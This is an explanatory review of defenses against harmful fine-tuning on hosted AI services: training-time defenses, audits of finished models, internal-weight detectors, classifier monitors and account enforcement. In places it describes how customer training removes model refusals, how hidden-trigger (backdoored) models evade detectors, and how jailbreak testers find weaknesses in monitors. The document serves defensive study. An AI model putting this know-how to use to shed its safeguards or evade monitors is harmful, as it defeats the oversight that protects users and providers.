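Antibody was tested on three open models, with 1,000 training examples of which 20% were harmful. The customer's task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. On Llama-2-7B, the harmful score was 23.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.2% with Antibody, while accuracy on the math problems rose from 10.9% to 15.1%. Both accuracies are low because Llama-2-7B is bad at math. The flat region alone reduced the harmful score to 13.0%, adding the weights reduced it to 4.4%, and adding the final refusal term reduced it to 1.2%. With the full method, the score stayed below 1.3% as the harmful share varied from zero to 25% of the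 data.

That last term has its own multiplier, and setting it too high lowered accuracy without improving safety. Raising the multiplier from 0.05 to 0.5 reduced math accuracy from 15.1% to 13.8%, while the harmful score rose slightly, from 1.2% to 1.7%.

The method did much worse on AlpacaEval, a collection of varied, open-ended instructions. It cut the harmful score only from 39.5% to 24.2%, and the share of answers that a judge preferred to a reference answer fell from 61.4% to 58.1%. Lisa reduced the harmful score to 11.4% on the same task. Nguyen and colleagues ran this test only once and trained for 100 passes over the data instead of 20, which may explain part of the gap. But many customers want a general assistant, and AlpacaEval resembles that use more closely than a set of math problems does.

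Antibody also slows down every customer's fine-tuning job, which took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26. Its safety training stage took nearly six times as long as usual, but the provider runs that stage only once.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test Antibody against an adversary who knew how it worked. In their nearest test, which used 100 harmful examples from an unfamiliar source, the scores still separated harmful examples from harmless ones. The protection weakened at high learning rates, which change the model's weights more at each step, but a hosted service can cap the learning rate. The weighting of examples shares a more basic weakness with line-by-line screening. It depends on how inclined the model is to refuse each example, so an example the model would readily answer gets a high weight, whatever the dataset as a whole teaches.

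### Surgery: a penalty inside the model

Surgery, by Liu and colleagues, keeps the form of the basic objective but replaces the safety loss with a measurement taken inside the model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Components called attention heads determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads give a disproportionate share of their attention to one token, often the first, even when it carries little meaning. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

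Liu and colleagues measured how strongly each head attends to the sink when a harmful request has a harmful answer, and again when it has a refusal. They call the difference sink divergence:

divergence = attention to the sink with harmful answers − attention to the sink with refusals

In an ordinary model, about half the heads have a positive divergence and half a negative one. Liu and colleagues noticed that more heads became positive as they put more harmful data into the training set, and they concluded that the positive heads help the model learn harmful behavior. Surgery therefore minimizes

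total loss = task loss + λ × the average over all heads of max(0, divergence)

A head that gives the sink 0.6 of its attention with harmful answers and 0.5 with refusals has a divergence of 0.1, and the penalty pushes that divergence down. If the two numbers are swapped, the head adds nothing to the penalty. The provider needs its own set of harmful answers and refusals to measure the divergence, but it does not train the model to reproduce them.

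The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the method. The shift toward positive heads was small. In one comparison, their number rose from 553 to 580 as the harmful share of the data rose from zero to half. Liu and colleagues also switched heads off, but their account of the results is contradictory. A heading states that removing the positive heads makes the model less harmful, while the text below it states the opposite.

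Whatever the reason, the penalty reduced harmful answers on all three models tested. The table compares these results with Antibody's. All accuracy figures are for GSM8K, and each pair shows the result of ordinary fine-tuning first, then the result with the defense.

| Defense | Model | Harmful share of data | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody | Llama-2-7B | 20% | 23.9% → 1.2% | 10.9% → 15.1% |
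| Antibody | Qwen-2-7B | 20% | 14.5% → 0.6% | 64.7% → 67.3% |
| Antibody | Gemma-2-9B | 20% | 32.1% → 0.9% | 56.7% → 57.4% |
| Surgery | Llama3-8B | 10% | 27.6% → 8.9% | 64.7% → 68.5% |
| Surgery | Gemma2-9B | 10% | 27.3% → 8.2% | 77.0% → 77.1% |
| Surgery | Qwen2.5-14B | 10% | 27.3% → 11.3% | 90.7% → 89.7% |

Antibody's lower scores do not show that it is a better defense than Surgery, because the two were tested under different conditions. Nguyen and colleagues ran their own safety training first and then trained a small set of added weights, while Liu and colleagues started from finished chat models and retrained all the weights. Surgery takes less computation, since it raised training time only from 0.19 to 0.24 hours and needs no special preparation of the base model.

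Surgery also helped when the customer's data contained nothing harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean math problems left Llama3-8B with a harmful score of 15.1%, and Surgery reduced this to 5.5%. This may be the paper's most useful result for a provider worried about customers accidentally weakening a model's safeguards.

The results are sensitive to the choice of λ. On Llama3-8B, raising it from 0.1 to 300 cut the harmful score from 25.0% to 8.9% without reducing accuracy, unlike in the toy model with one weight. On Qwen2.5-14B, raising it from 300 to 500 roughly doubled the harmful score, to 22.2%, and reduced accuracy to 86.7%. A provider would have to find a suitable value for each base model, and a value that worked for math problems might not suit another customer's task.

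The main experiments do not include an adversary who knew about the penalty. Liu and colleagues varied the amount of harmful data and the customer's task. They also measured the harmful score on two further sets of malicious requests, and it fell from 28.8% to 9.5% on HarmBench and from 30.9% to 13.0% on SorryBench. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a widely used collection of harmful examples has overlaps between the parts meant for defense, attack and evaluation, and Surgery's main tests draw on data from the same source. An overlap would make a defense look better than it is, but it would be less likely to affect HarmBench and SorryBench, so those two results deserve some weight.

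It is hard to know how well either defense would work on a large commercial model. Li and colleagues found in their experiments that a defense's success depended on both the model's architecture and its earlier safety training. The models in the table have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all the training was supervised. Nguyen and colleagues leave preference optimization and reinforcement fine-tuning to future work.

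### Repairing refusals at the end of training

A provider can also let the customer's training run normally, then restore the refusals before handing over the model. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, did this with a single safety example, a question about getting around security checks paired with a polite refusal. They searched 256 candidates for the one that best restored the original model's behavior on harmful requests without affecting performance on the customer's task.

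The researchers trained three open models on 100 harmful examples and then applied the repair. The table gives the share of malicious requests each model answered.

| Model | Original | After harmful training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three models ended up refusing slightly more often than at the start. In separate tests with customer data for writing database queries and solving math problems, the repair reduced task performance by at most 0.3 points.

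Zhang and colleagues also compared the repair with earlier defenses on Llama-2-7B-Chat. After ordinary fine-tuning to write database queries, the model answered 15.4% of malicious requests. Lisa reduced this only to 12.0%, a much weaker result than in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, and cut performance on the queries from 99.4% to 94.3%. A method that limits changes to the first words of a reply, the part that safety training mostly affects, lowered the rate to 3.3% and kept query performance at 98.5%. The best earlier defense brought the rate to zero with almost no loss on the queries, but added about two and a half hours of computing. The repair also reached zero, with no loss on the queries, and took one or two minutes.

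The repair also worked on GPT-4.1, a commercial model. After training on the same database task, GPT-4.1 answered 12.4% of malicious requests. The repair reduced this to zero, while performance on the database queries fell from 100% to 99.8%. It used ten safety examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts.

The repair takes so few resources that a host could routinely apply it to every fine-tuned model, without first deciding which customers to suspect. However, the repair restores refusals, and the tests measured little else about safety. If the model learned something dangerous from the customer's data, the repair may not remove it, and the model could still reveal it in response to a request it does not detect as harmful.

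## Can tests of the finished model catch what screening missed?

Testing a finished model can catch accidental damage that scanning the training file misses, but it is less reliable against customers who hide what they are doing. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an automated auditor that detected 56.2% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%.

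### How OpenAI and Microsoft test a finished model

OpenAI sets a separate threshold for each of its 13 safety categories and blocks a model if too many examples fail in any one of them. The categories include threats, propaganda, violence, self-harm and sensitive data. The customer can look up the results by category and use them to choose better training data. OpenAI's guide does not state the thresholds or the number of examples, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the check is.

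Microsoft simulates a conversation with the finished model, as it does when testing base models, and looks for harmful replies in the same four categories as its data scan. If the rate of harmful replies is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model and does not pay for the training run. Microsoft tells the customer the categories and suggests reviewing the data and resubmitting the job. This helps honest customers, but it also lets malicious ones try again unless Microsoft counts repeated failures against the account.

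Microsoft's *safety evaluations transparency note* describes a related tool that customers can run on their own applications. One GPT-4o model generates adversarial prompts for the application, and another rates the risk in each result from very low to high.

Both companies check the model's replies for harmful text, so they can miss a harmful purpose. The fake bank help desk, for example, might pass in every category. OpenAI at least tests for advice on illegal acts, which is not one of Microsoft's four categories.

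### Safety scores vary from test to test

A pass threshold works best if the same training recipe gets about the same score each time. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores are that consistent, using 150 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. They counted how many of 440 unsafe instructions each model carried out.

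In the most extreme case, two Llama models trained with the same recipe but different seeds carried out 73% and 82% of the instructions. Chance also affects how a model writes its answers, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, while at higher settings it sometimes picks others. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. At 0.7, repeated tests of the same model gave different scores, and these generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. One model refused a request to insult Asian students in one run and wrote xenophobic abuse in another.

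A gap of nine points would not have mattered for those two Llama models, because both would have failed any sensible threshold, but it could matter for a model close to the threshold. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Answers flipped between refusal and compliance at a rate of 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature one.

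Asking more questions reduces this problem. Suppose a provider rejects any model that gives harmful answers to more than 10% of the questions in any of 13 categories. A model with a true rate of 5% in every category should pass, but with ten questions per category it has a 69% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.914^13 ≈ 0.69). With 100 questions per category, the chance is 14%. A model with a true rate of 15% in a single category should fail, but it would pass that category 54% of the time with ten questions and about 10% of the time with 100.

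Verdicts can also change because the provider changes its system. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that a version of GPT-4.1 mini had failed the safety check, although an earlier model trained with the same data, seed and settings had passed. The data paired questions about data analysis with plans for answering them. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem, so the fault was probably OpenAI's.

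The results for accidental damage were better. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI on Alpaca and Dolly, the two harmless datasets that had weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo in the 2023 experiments. This time the fine-tuned models carried out fewer unsafe instructions than the original. A test that only blocks bad models cannot make a model safer, so OpenAI probably also added protection during training or use, though Fraser and colleagues could not tell which.

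### An auditor that investigates each job

Standard tests use the same questions for every model, but some harmful models misbehave only under conditions those questions don't reproduce. The provider can also look for clues in the customer's training file, and Egler and colleagues designed their auditor to do this.

The auditor is Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, with instructions and six tools. It can read training examples one at a time or get a summary of the whole file from a smaller model. It can ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question and compare their answers. It can run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests, or adapt those requests to fit what it found in the training data. It can also write and run code. The auditor decides which tools to use and in what order. It then reports a risk score from 0 to 10 with supporting evidence, and the provider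 chooses the score at which to flag a job.

Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on eight kinds of attack that basic moderation had missed. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged no examples in most of the attack datasets. The team also trained five harmless models, on general instructions, ordinary chat answers, protein data, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. They made all 13 models by training OpenAI's models through its fine-tuning service. They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of over 1,400 audits.

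The table gives the detection rate at three false positive rates. In the last row, a lead auditor reads the reports from ten separate audits and investigates further before giving its own score.

| What the auditor could use | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
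| The same, plus the adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All the main tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits combined, with training data and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The first row is closest to what OpenAI and Microsoft do. Adding the training data and a benchmark adapted to it more than doubled the detection rate at 1% false positives. With all the main tools, the auditor caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time.

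The 1% figure comes from one wrongly flagged audit out of 100, and those 100 covered only five harmless models. A true rate of 5% would also be consistent with that result. A threshold strict enough to avoid that one mistake would have caught only 6.2% of the attacks, so the result depends heavily on a single audit. The combined audits still caught 49.4% of the attacks with no false positives.

Some of the high scores for harmless models were also reasonable. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. The auditor suspected the protein model of giving out false medical information. Egler and colleagues count such scores against the auditor because those customers had not attacked the model, but a provider would want to know if a customer had accidentally weakened a model's refusals.

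A different set of attacks could also give a rate well above or below 56.2%. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors for *AuditBench* and found that audit success varied greatly with the training method. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, which are closer to the sample answers that fine-tuning customers upload.

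Egler and colleagues do not consider their auditor ready for use, because attackers would still often get past it. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed. Newer models may make better auditors than Claude Sonnet 4, though attackers can use newer models too.

### When nearly all customers are honest

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are malicious. With a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%, the auditor catches about 6 of the 10 and misses 4. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless jobs. Only about 5% of the flags are correct. The general formula is

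share of flags that are correct = *m* × *d* / [*m* × *d* + (1 − *m*) × *f*]

where *m* is the share of jobs that are malicious, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. Here it gives 0.001 × 0.562 / (0.001 × 0.562 + 0.999 × 0.01), or about 0.053. The answer depends strongly on how common misuse is. With 100 malicious jobs instead of 10, about 36% of the flags would be correct, and with only one, fewer than 1% would be.

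If the provider blocked every flagged job automatically, it would turn away about 17 honest customers for each malicious one. The combined audits look more suitable for automatic blocking, since they would catch about 5 of the 10 malicious jobs and flagged no harmless models in the tests. But if their true false positive rate were 3%, 100 audits of harmless models would produce no false positives about 5% of the time. With a 3% rate, the provider would wrongly block about 300 of the 10,000 customers.

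Human review makes better use of a weak signal. Reviewers would look at 106 jobs instead of 10,000, starting with the auditor's evidence. At an hour per job, this would take one person less than three weeks. Reviewers could also fit the response to the case. If an honest customer's model no longer refuses harmful requests, for example, the provider could repair the model and test it again. Review would not catch the four malicious jobs that the auditor missed. The provider could only catch those later, by monitoring the models in use.

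The audits are cheap. One that used only the training data and questions to both models took several minutes and cost about $1, while Egler and colleagues paid an average of $120 for each fine-tuning job. Auditing all 10,000 jobs this way would cost about $10,000. The full set of tools costs more, and a combined audit presumably costs over $10, so a provider might run combined audits only on jobs that a simpler audit had flagged. That would reduce false accusations, but it wouldn't catch any malicious jobs that the simpler audit had missed.

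### Looking inside the model

An auditor that relies on a model's answers can miss behavior that its questions do not trigger. Two methods from 2026 instead compare a model's internals before and after fine-tuning. Their developers measure success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

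Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, uses a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it passes from layer to layer as it processes text. The method runs 10 to 30 prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model and subtracts one set of hidden states from the other at a middle layer. It then filters the difference with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The filter removes features that mostly reflect writing style. The score for each prompt is

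score = ‖filtered (hidden state after − hidden state before)‖²

which is large if fine-tuning changed the model's processing in ways that go beyond style. An auditor averages the scores and compares the result with the average for a harmless fine-tuned version of the same model.

On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, CANARY had an AUROC of 1.000 when only 1% of the training examples contained harmful medical advice. A comparison method that relied on the model's output detected nothing until the share reached 7.5%. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random text did not raise CANARY's score, which suggests that it responds to more than fine-tuning itself.

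The AUROC was lower on SmolLM2-1.7B, at about 0.82. It was also lower, at 0.82 to 0.86, when Parekh trained the Qwen model with a small LoRA adapter. That is a serious limitation for a fine-tuning host, since LoRA is a common way to customize models and the one Tinker uses. The largest model tested had about 2 billion parameters, and Parekh leaves models of 70 billion or more to future work.

A related method monitors the model during use rather than testing it before release. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports detecting one family of attacks with over 99% accuracy by reading a model's internal activity as it processes requests.

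Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, do not run the model at all. Their method, TRACE, subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and compares the change with those in reference models. The auditor trains these beforehand from the same base model, some only on harmful answers, some on refusals and some on ordinary tasks. TRACE then approximates the unknown change as a mixture:

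weight change ≈ *a* × (average harmful change) + *b* × (average harmless change)

The score is *a* / (*a* + *b*), where neither number can be negative. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.6, the score is 0.25. The score rises with the share of training examples that were harmful, but a score of 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of the examples were harmful. Across 760 checkpoints from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the score and this share was at least 0.986 for every model.

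TRACE's AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 in four settings, including one with harmful data from a source that the reference models had not used. In another, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same harmful requests, one with compliant answers and one with refusals. TRACE separated these with an AUROC of 0.988, so it should not flag a customer who trains a model to refuse such requests. They also tested CANARY in the same four settings and got an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.73, though their use of LoRA for training may explain part of the drop.

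Hidden triggers were much harder to detect. On models that misbehave only in response to a particular cue, TRACE's AUROC was 0.232, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to rate the harmful models as safer than the harmless ones. AUROC rose to 0.721 after Bao and colleagues added 24 reference models per base model with the same kind of trigger. A provider would therefore have to anticipate the type of attack, and even then the method would make many mistakes.

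| Method | What it examines | What the provider needs for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent | Training data and answers | The customer's file and the original model |
| CANARY | Hidden states | A trusted original model, an autoencoder trained on it, some unlabeled prompts, and a harmless fine-tuned version |
| TRACE | Weight changes | A trusted original model and about four to eight reference models of each of three kinds, plus more for hidden triggers |

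A provider that hosts its own models already has the original weights. It would have to prepare the other reference material separately for each base model, which may be practical for five models but less so for dozens. It would also have to choose a threshold and measure the false positive rate, because even a high AUROC does not show how many honest customers a check would flag when misuse is rare.

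The comparison model also needs to closely match the model being tested. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built five versions of Qwen3.5-4B with hidden behaviors. For each one, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that looked like detections when compared with the original model proved false when compared with the controls. In one, the method ranked the trigger highly because the model had learned to read it, and it ranked the trigger just as highly in the harmless control. They also compared methods based on weights, internal activity and output, and each method failed on at least one hidden behavior or attempt at evasion.

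## How well does monitoring use and closing accounts work?

If a harmful model passes every test before release, a provider that hosts it may still catch it once people start using it. For some dangers, such as help with chemical weapons, automated monitors are now cheap to run and rarely interrupt harmless use. Fraud and propaganda are harder to recognize from a single message, and providers have learned of some operations only from outsiders. Closing an account stops only that account, and its owner may soon open another.

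### From a flagged request to a closed account

In its guidance for developers, OpenAI describes how it enforces its rules on GPT-5. Software sorts each request by risk. If a business's requests repeatedly reach a high-risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the high-risk requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the business loses access to GPT-5.

Suppose the study company runs its tutor on GPT-5 for 5,000 students, and one student keeps asking how to make a dangerous chemical. Every request reaches OpenAI through the company's account. OpenAI would warn the company and might cut off all 5,000 students a week later.

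To avoid this, the company can attach a **safety identifier** to each request, a code that stays the same for each student. OpenAI suggests making the code by hashing an email address or username, which turns it into a string of characters that doesn't reveal the original. OpenAI can then tell that the suspicious requests come from one person without learning who it is. It may first delay that student's replies while it runs more checks, and if a check fails, the student gets no reply. If OpenAI is highly confident that there was a violation, it blocks the identifier, and the other 4,999 students can keep using the tutor.

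The identifiers are optional, and because the business supplies them, they depend on its honesty. The company also has to stop a blocked student from opening a new account. Mistakes are hard to correct because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier. If the business itself is the problem, as with the fake bank help desk, OpenAI has to act against the whole account.

Seven days' notice gives an honest company time to find one bad user, but it would be far too long to give a hacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one intrusion in which the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. OpenAI does not promise a week's notice in every case, and it warns in its guidance that it may limit access or block an account in response to suspicious activity.

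### Why a monitor can outlast the model's refusals

A customer's training can change a model's refusals, but it doesn't affect a monitor that runs as a separate model with its own weights. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, accordingly treats detection as a different kind of safeguard from training a model to refuse, and describes developers using several kinds in layers.

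If the monitor works equally well on every model's answers, then

harmful requests that succeed = share the model answers × monitor's evasion rate

In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. A monitor that missed 5% of harmful answers would let through answers to about 0.09% of harmful requests before the fine-tuning and 4.4% after it. With the same monitor, about 50 times as many harmful answers would reach the user, because the model would no longer refuse most harmful requests.

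However, a monitor might work less well on a fine-tuned model. Customers who train a model influence how its answers look, and unusual answers may be harder for the monitor to recognize. Like the earlier checks, the monitor can miss dangers it was not built to detect.

### How often current classifiers make mistakes, and what they cost

Anthropic trains monitors called Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic conversations, which are generated from written rules about what its Claude models may discuss. The rules in the main tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that checks conversations in two stages.

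The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that the system applies to the hidden states Claude already produces as it writes. At each token it estimates

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of hidden-state values from all the model's layers, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The system averages the scores of nearby tokens before applying σ, so that one odd word does not trigger it. The probe needs very little computation. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, it would take about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

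If the probe's score passes a threshold, the conversation goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45. In a trial on a month of real traffic to the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the second classifier, which takes more compute and didn't have to run on the rest.

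The table compares this system with three earlier ones. One attack strategy got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, which is a serious weakness.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
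| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newest system requires roughly 1% more computation, compared with 23.7% more for the first version in 2025. The first version also refused an additional 0.38% of harmless queries.

The new refusal rate of 0.05% covers all queries, including harmful ones. Because almost all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher. A service with 10 million queries a day could still mistakenly refuse up to 5,000 of them.

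Those mistakes probably affect some users more than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a fairly easy chemistry test but 26% from an expert-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. In the newer work, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A company that fine-tunes a model for professional chemists might therefore have many more harmless requests flagged than the average suggests.

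The share of misuse that the system misses is harder to estimate. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the newest version and found one serious weakness. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on all eight questions. The rate of 0.0051 per 1,000 attempts depends on that one discovery, and a second would have raised it to 0.0101, above the rates for both systems in the middle of the table. The rate measures how often testers discovered a successful strategy, not how often people would evade the system, since someone who has such a strategy can use it repeatedly.

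A separate test comes closer to measuring how often attackers evade monitoring. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attempts to get weapons information, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. People who can see a monitor's responses and adjust would probably succeed more often.

The newest system also raises a problem for fine-tuning hosts, because its first stage is a probe trained on the hidden states of a particular version of Claude, and fine-tuning changes those states. If this made the probe less sensitive, fewer harmful conversations would reach the second classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on Anthropic's own models but not on versions that customers had fine-tuned. A host could retrain the probe for each custom model, or instead use two classifiers that are separate from the model, which would take about eight times as much computation.

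### How OpenAI and Anthropic found the accounts they banned

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a dating scam much like the fake bank help desk. The scam, very likely run from Cambodia, targeted men in Indonesia. Social media ads led them to a chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. The men then moved to a messaging app, where scammers pressed them to make larger and larger payments.

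OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer over a scam that was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, although it based that assessment mainly on the scammers' own messages, which it could not verify. OpenAI mentions instructions but no fine-tuning, so there would probably have been no training data to check.

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds misuse through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Outsiders have provided important leads to both companies:

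- OpenAI began investigating a probably Russian account that wrote articles about African politics after a lead from Meta, which banned the Facebook pages that posted some of its content.
- A lead from WhatsApp started the investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which concerned investment, romance and gambling scams run from Cambodia.
- A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to an account that was writing Russian state propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

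Outside help is valuable in such cases because the model's provider can't see much of the evidence. A request for an article that praises a president could come from a columnist or a propagandist. Meta could see that the article later appeared on a page that posed as a Kenyan news outlet but had administrators in Russia.

An AI provider, by contrast, can see an operation while its members are still planning. Anthropic removed an account that a French advertising agency had used to fill about 70 fake news sites. It describes this as an early intervention because the sites had not yet built a real audience, but they had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

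Some misuse lasts for weeks. One group of criminals stole an API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organizations using only stolen keys, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Misuse of a stolen key is harder to spot because the provider sees it under the real customer's name, and that customer also pays for the computing.

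Denying someone a model may not stop their operation either. A person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same person later used ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI also found signs that the wider effort used locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones.

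These cases are poor evidence of what typical misuse looks like. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, and a company may find it easier to write about an investigation that succeeded. The cases also involve people using the companies' standard models, so they provide little evidence of how well either company would detect misuse of a fine-tuned model.

### Why counting bans does not give an evasion rate

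Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts in that period, but only these had enough detail to study. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts networks rather than accounts, and says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 since February 2024.

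Calculating an evasion rate from such a count requires knowing how many cases the company missed. Suppose the company caught 832 malicious accounts in total. The evasion rate would be 17% if there were 1,000 malicious accounts and 92% if there were 10,000.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. The share of banned users that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year it studied to 56% in the second half. Anthropic sees this as consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous. But the share would also rise if the company had become better at finding dangerous users or had started prioritizing them.

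Providers could estimate what share of misuse they catch in at least two ways. They could have testers misuse the service from realistic accounts, without telling the enforcement team which accounts are tests, and count how many get caught. They could also check how many of the accounts reported by outside partners their own tools had already flagged. If partners reported 50 malicious accounts and the provider had already flagged 30 of them, its detection rate for accounts of that kind would be about 60%. The estimate would be wrong if partners tended to notice the accounts that were easiest, or hardest, for the provider to find. OpenAI and Anthropic credit outsiders for individual cases, but those credits don't show how often the companies' own tools had already flagged the accounts.

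### OpenAI's GPT Store as a test of policing

Published assistants are easier to study than private accounts because outsiders can collect them and check them against the rules. OpenAI has let people publish custom assistants, called GPTs, in its GPT Store.

The largest of the studies discussed here, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), collected 119,274 GPTs from OpenAI's store and unofficial ones. It also examined 4,592 Actions, which let GPTs exchange data with outside services. The researchers used a language model to classify the data each Action collected and compare it with the Action's privacy policy.

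Nearly half the Actions collected at least five types of data, and a fifth collected more than ten. Only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected. Several collected passwords or other sensitive information, which OpenAI's rules explicitly prohibit. The other 94.2% did not necessarily break OpenAI's rules, since an unclear privacy policy is not the same as a prohibited use. The 5.8% figure also depends on the language model having analyzed thousands of policies correctly.

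*Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) examined compliance with a simpler rule. OpenAI requires GPTs that use outside services to link to a privacy policy, but it does not review what the policies contain. Of 109 web domains belonging to such services, 92 had a policy that the researchers could open. The other 17, about one in six, failed a check that software could perform in seconds. Most of their links were broken or led only to a company's homepage, and one was a placeholder.

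*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found several chatbots by searching the GPT Store for "girlfriend", although OpenAI had banned GPTs devoted to romantic relationships. It also argued that banning keywords would not stop determined builders. The search found examples of such chatbots but did not measure how common they were, and OpenAI may have changed its enforcement since.

These findings show that OpenAI missed some violations that outsiders could find by collecting public listings or searching for a single word. A scheme like the fake help desk, with an ordinary public description, would be harder to spot. None of the findings measures the rate of rule-breaking across the whole store.

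### New accounts, stolen keys and resold access

A ban works only as long as the person behind the account stays away. OpenAI's 2025 threat report described a likely Russian influence operation that had returned to misuse. Anthropic found influence operations that rotated accounts and hid their locations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, likely from China, that used ChatGPT even though OpenAI does not allow access from there. OpenAI eventually banned both, so monitoring caught people whom the country restriction had failed to keep out.

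The value of a ban depends on how quickly the provider detects misuse and how long the person needs to get back in. If each account lasts *D* days before a ban and a replacement takes *R* days, then

share of time with access = *D* / (*D* + *R*)

| Days until the ban | Days to get a new account | Share of time with access |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 95% |
| 21 | 7 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 7 | 13% |

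Faster detection helps much more if replacing a banned account is slow. Checking customers' identities at sign-up could slow it down, so a restriction at the start can make later enforcement more effective. Fine-tuning on a hosted service may have a similar effect. A banned customer who cannot download the model has to train it again under a new account and pass the data scan and safety tests again. By contrast, the maker of a banned custom assistant can reuse the same instructions within minutes.

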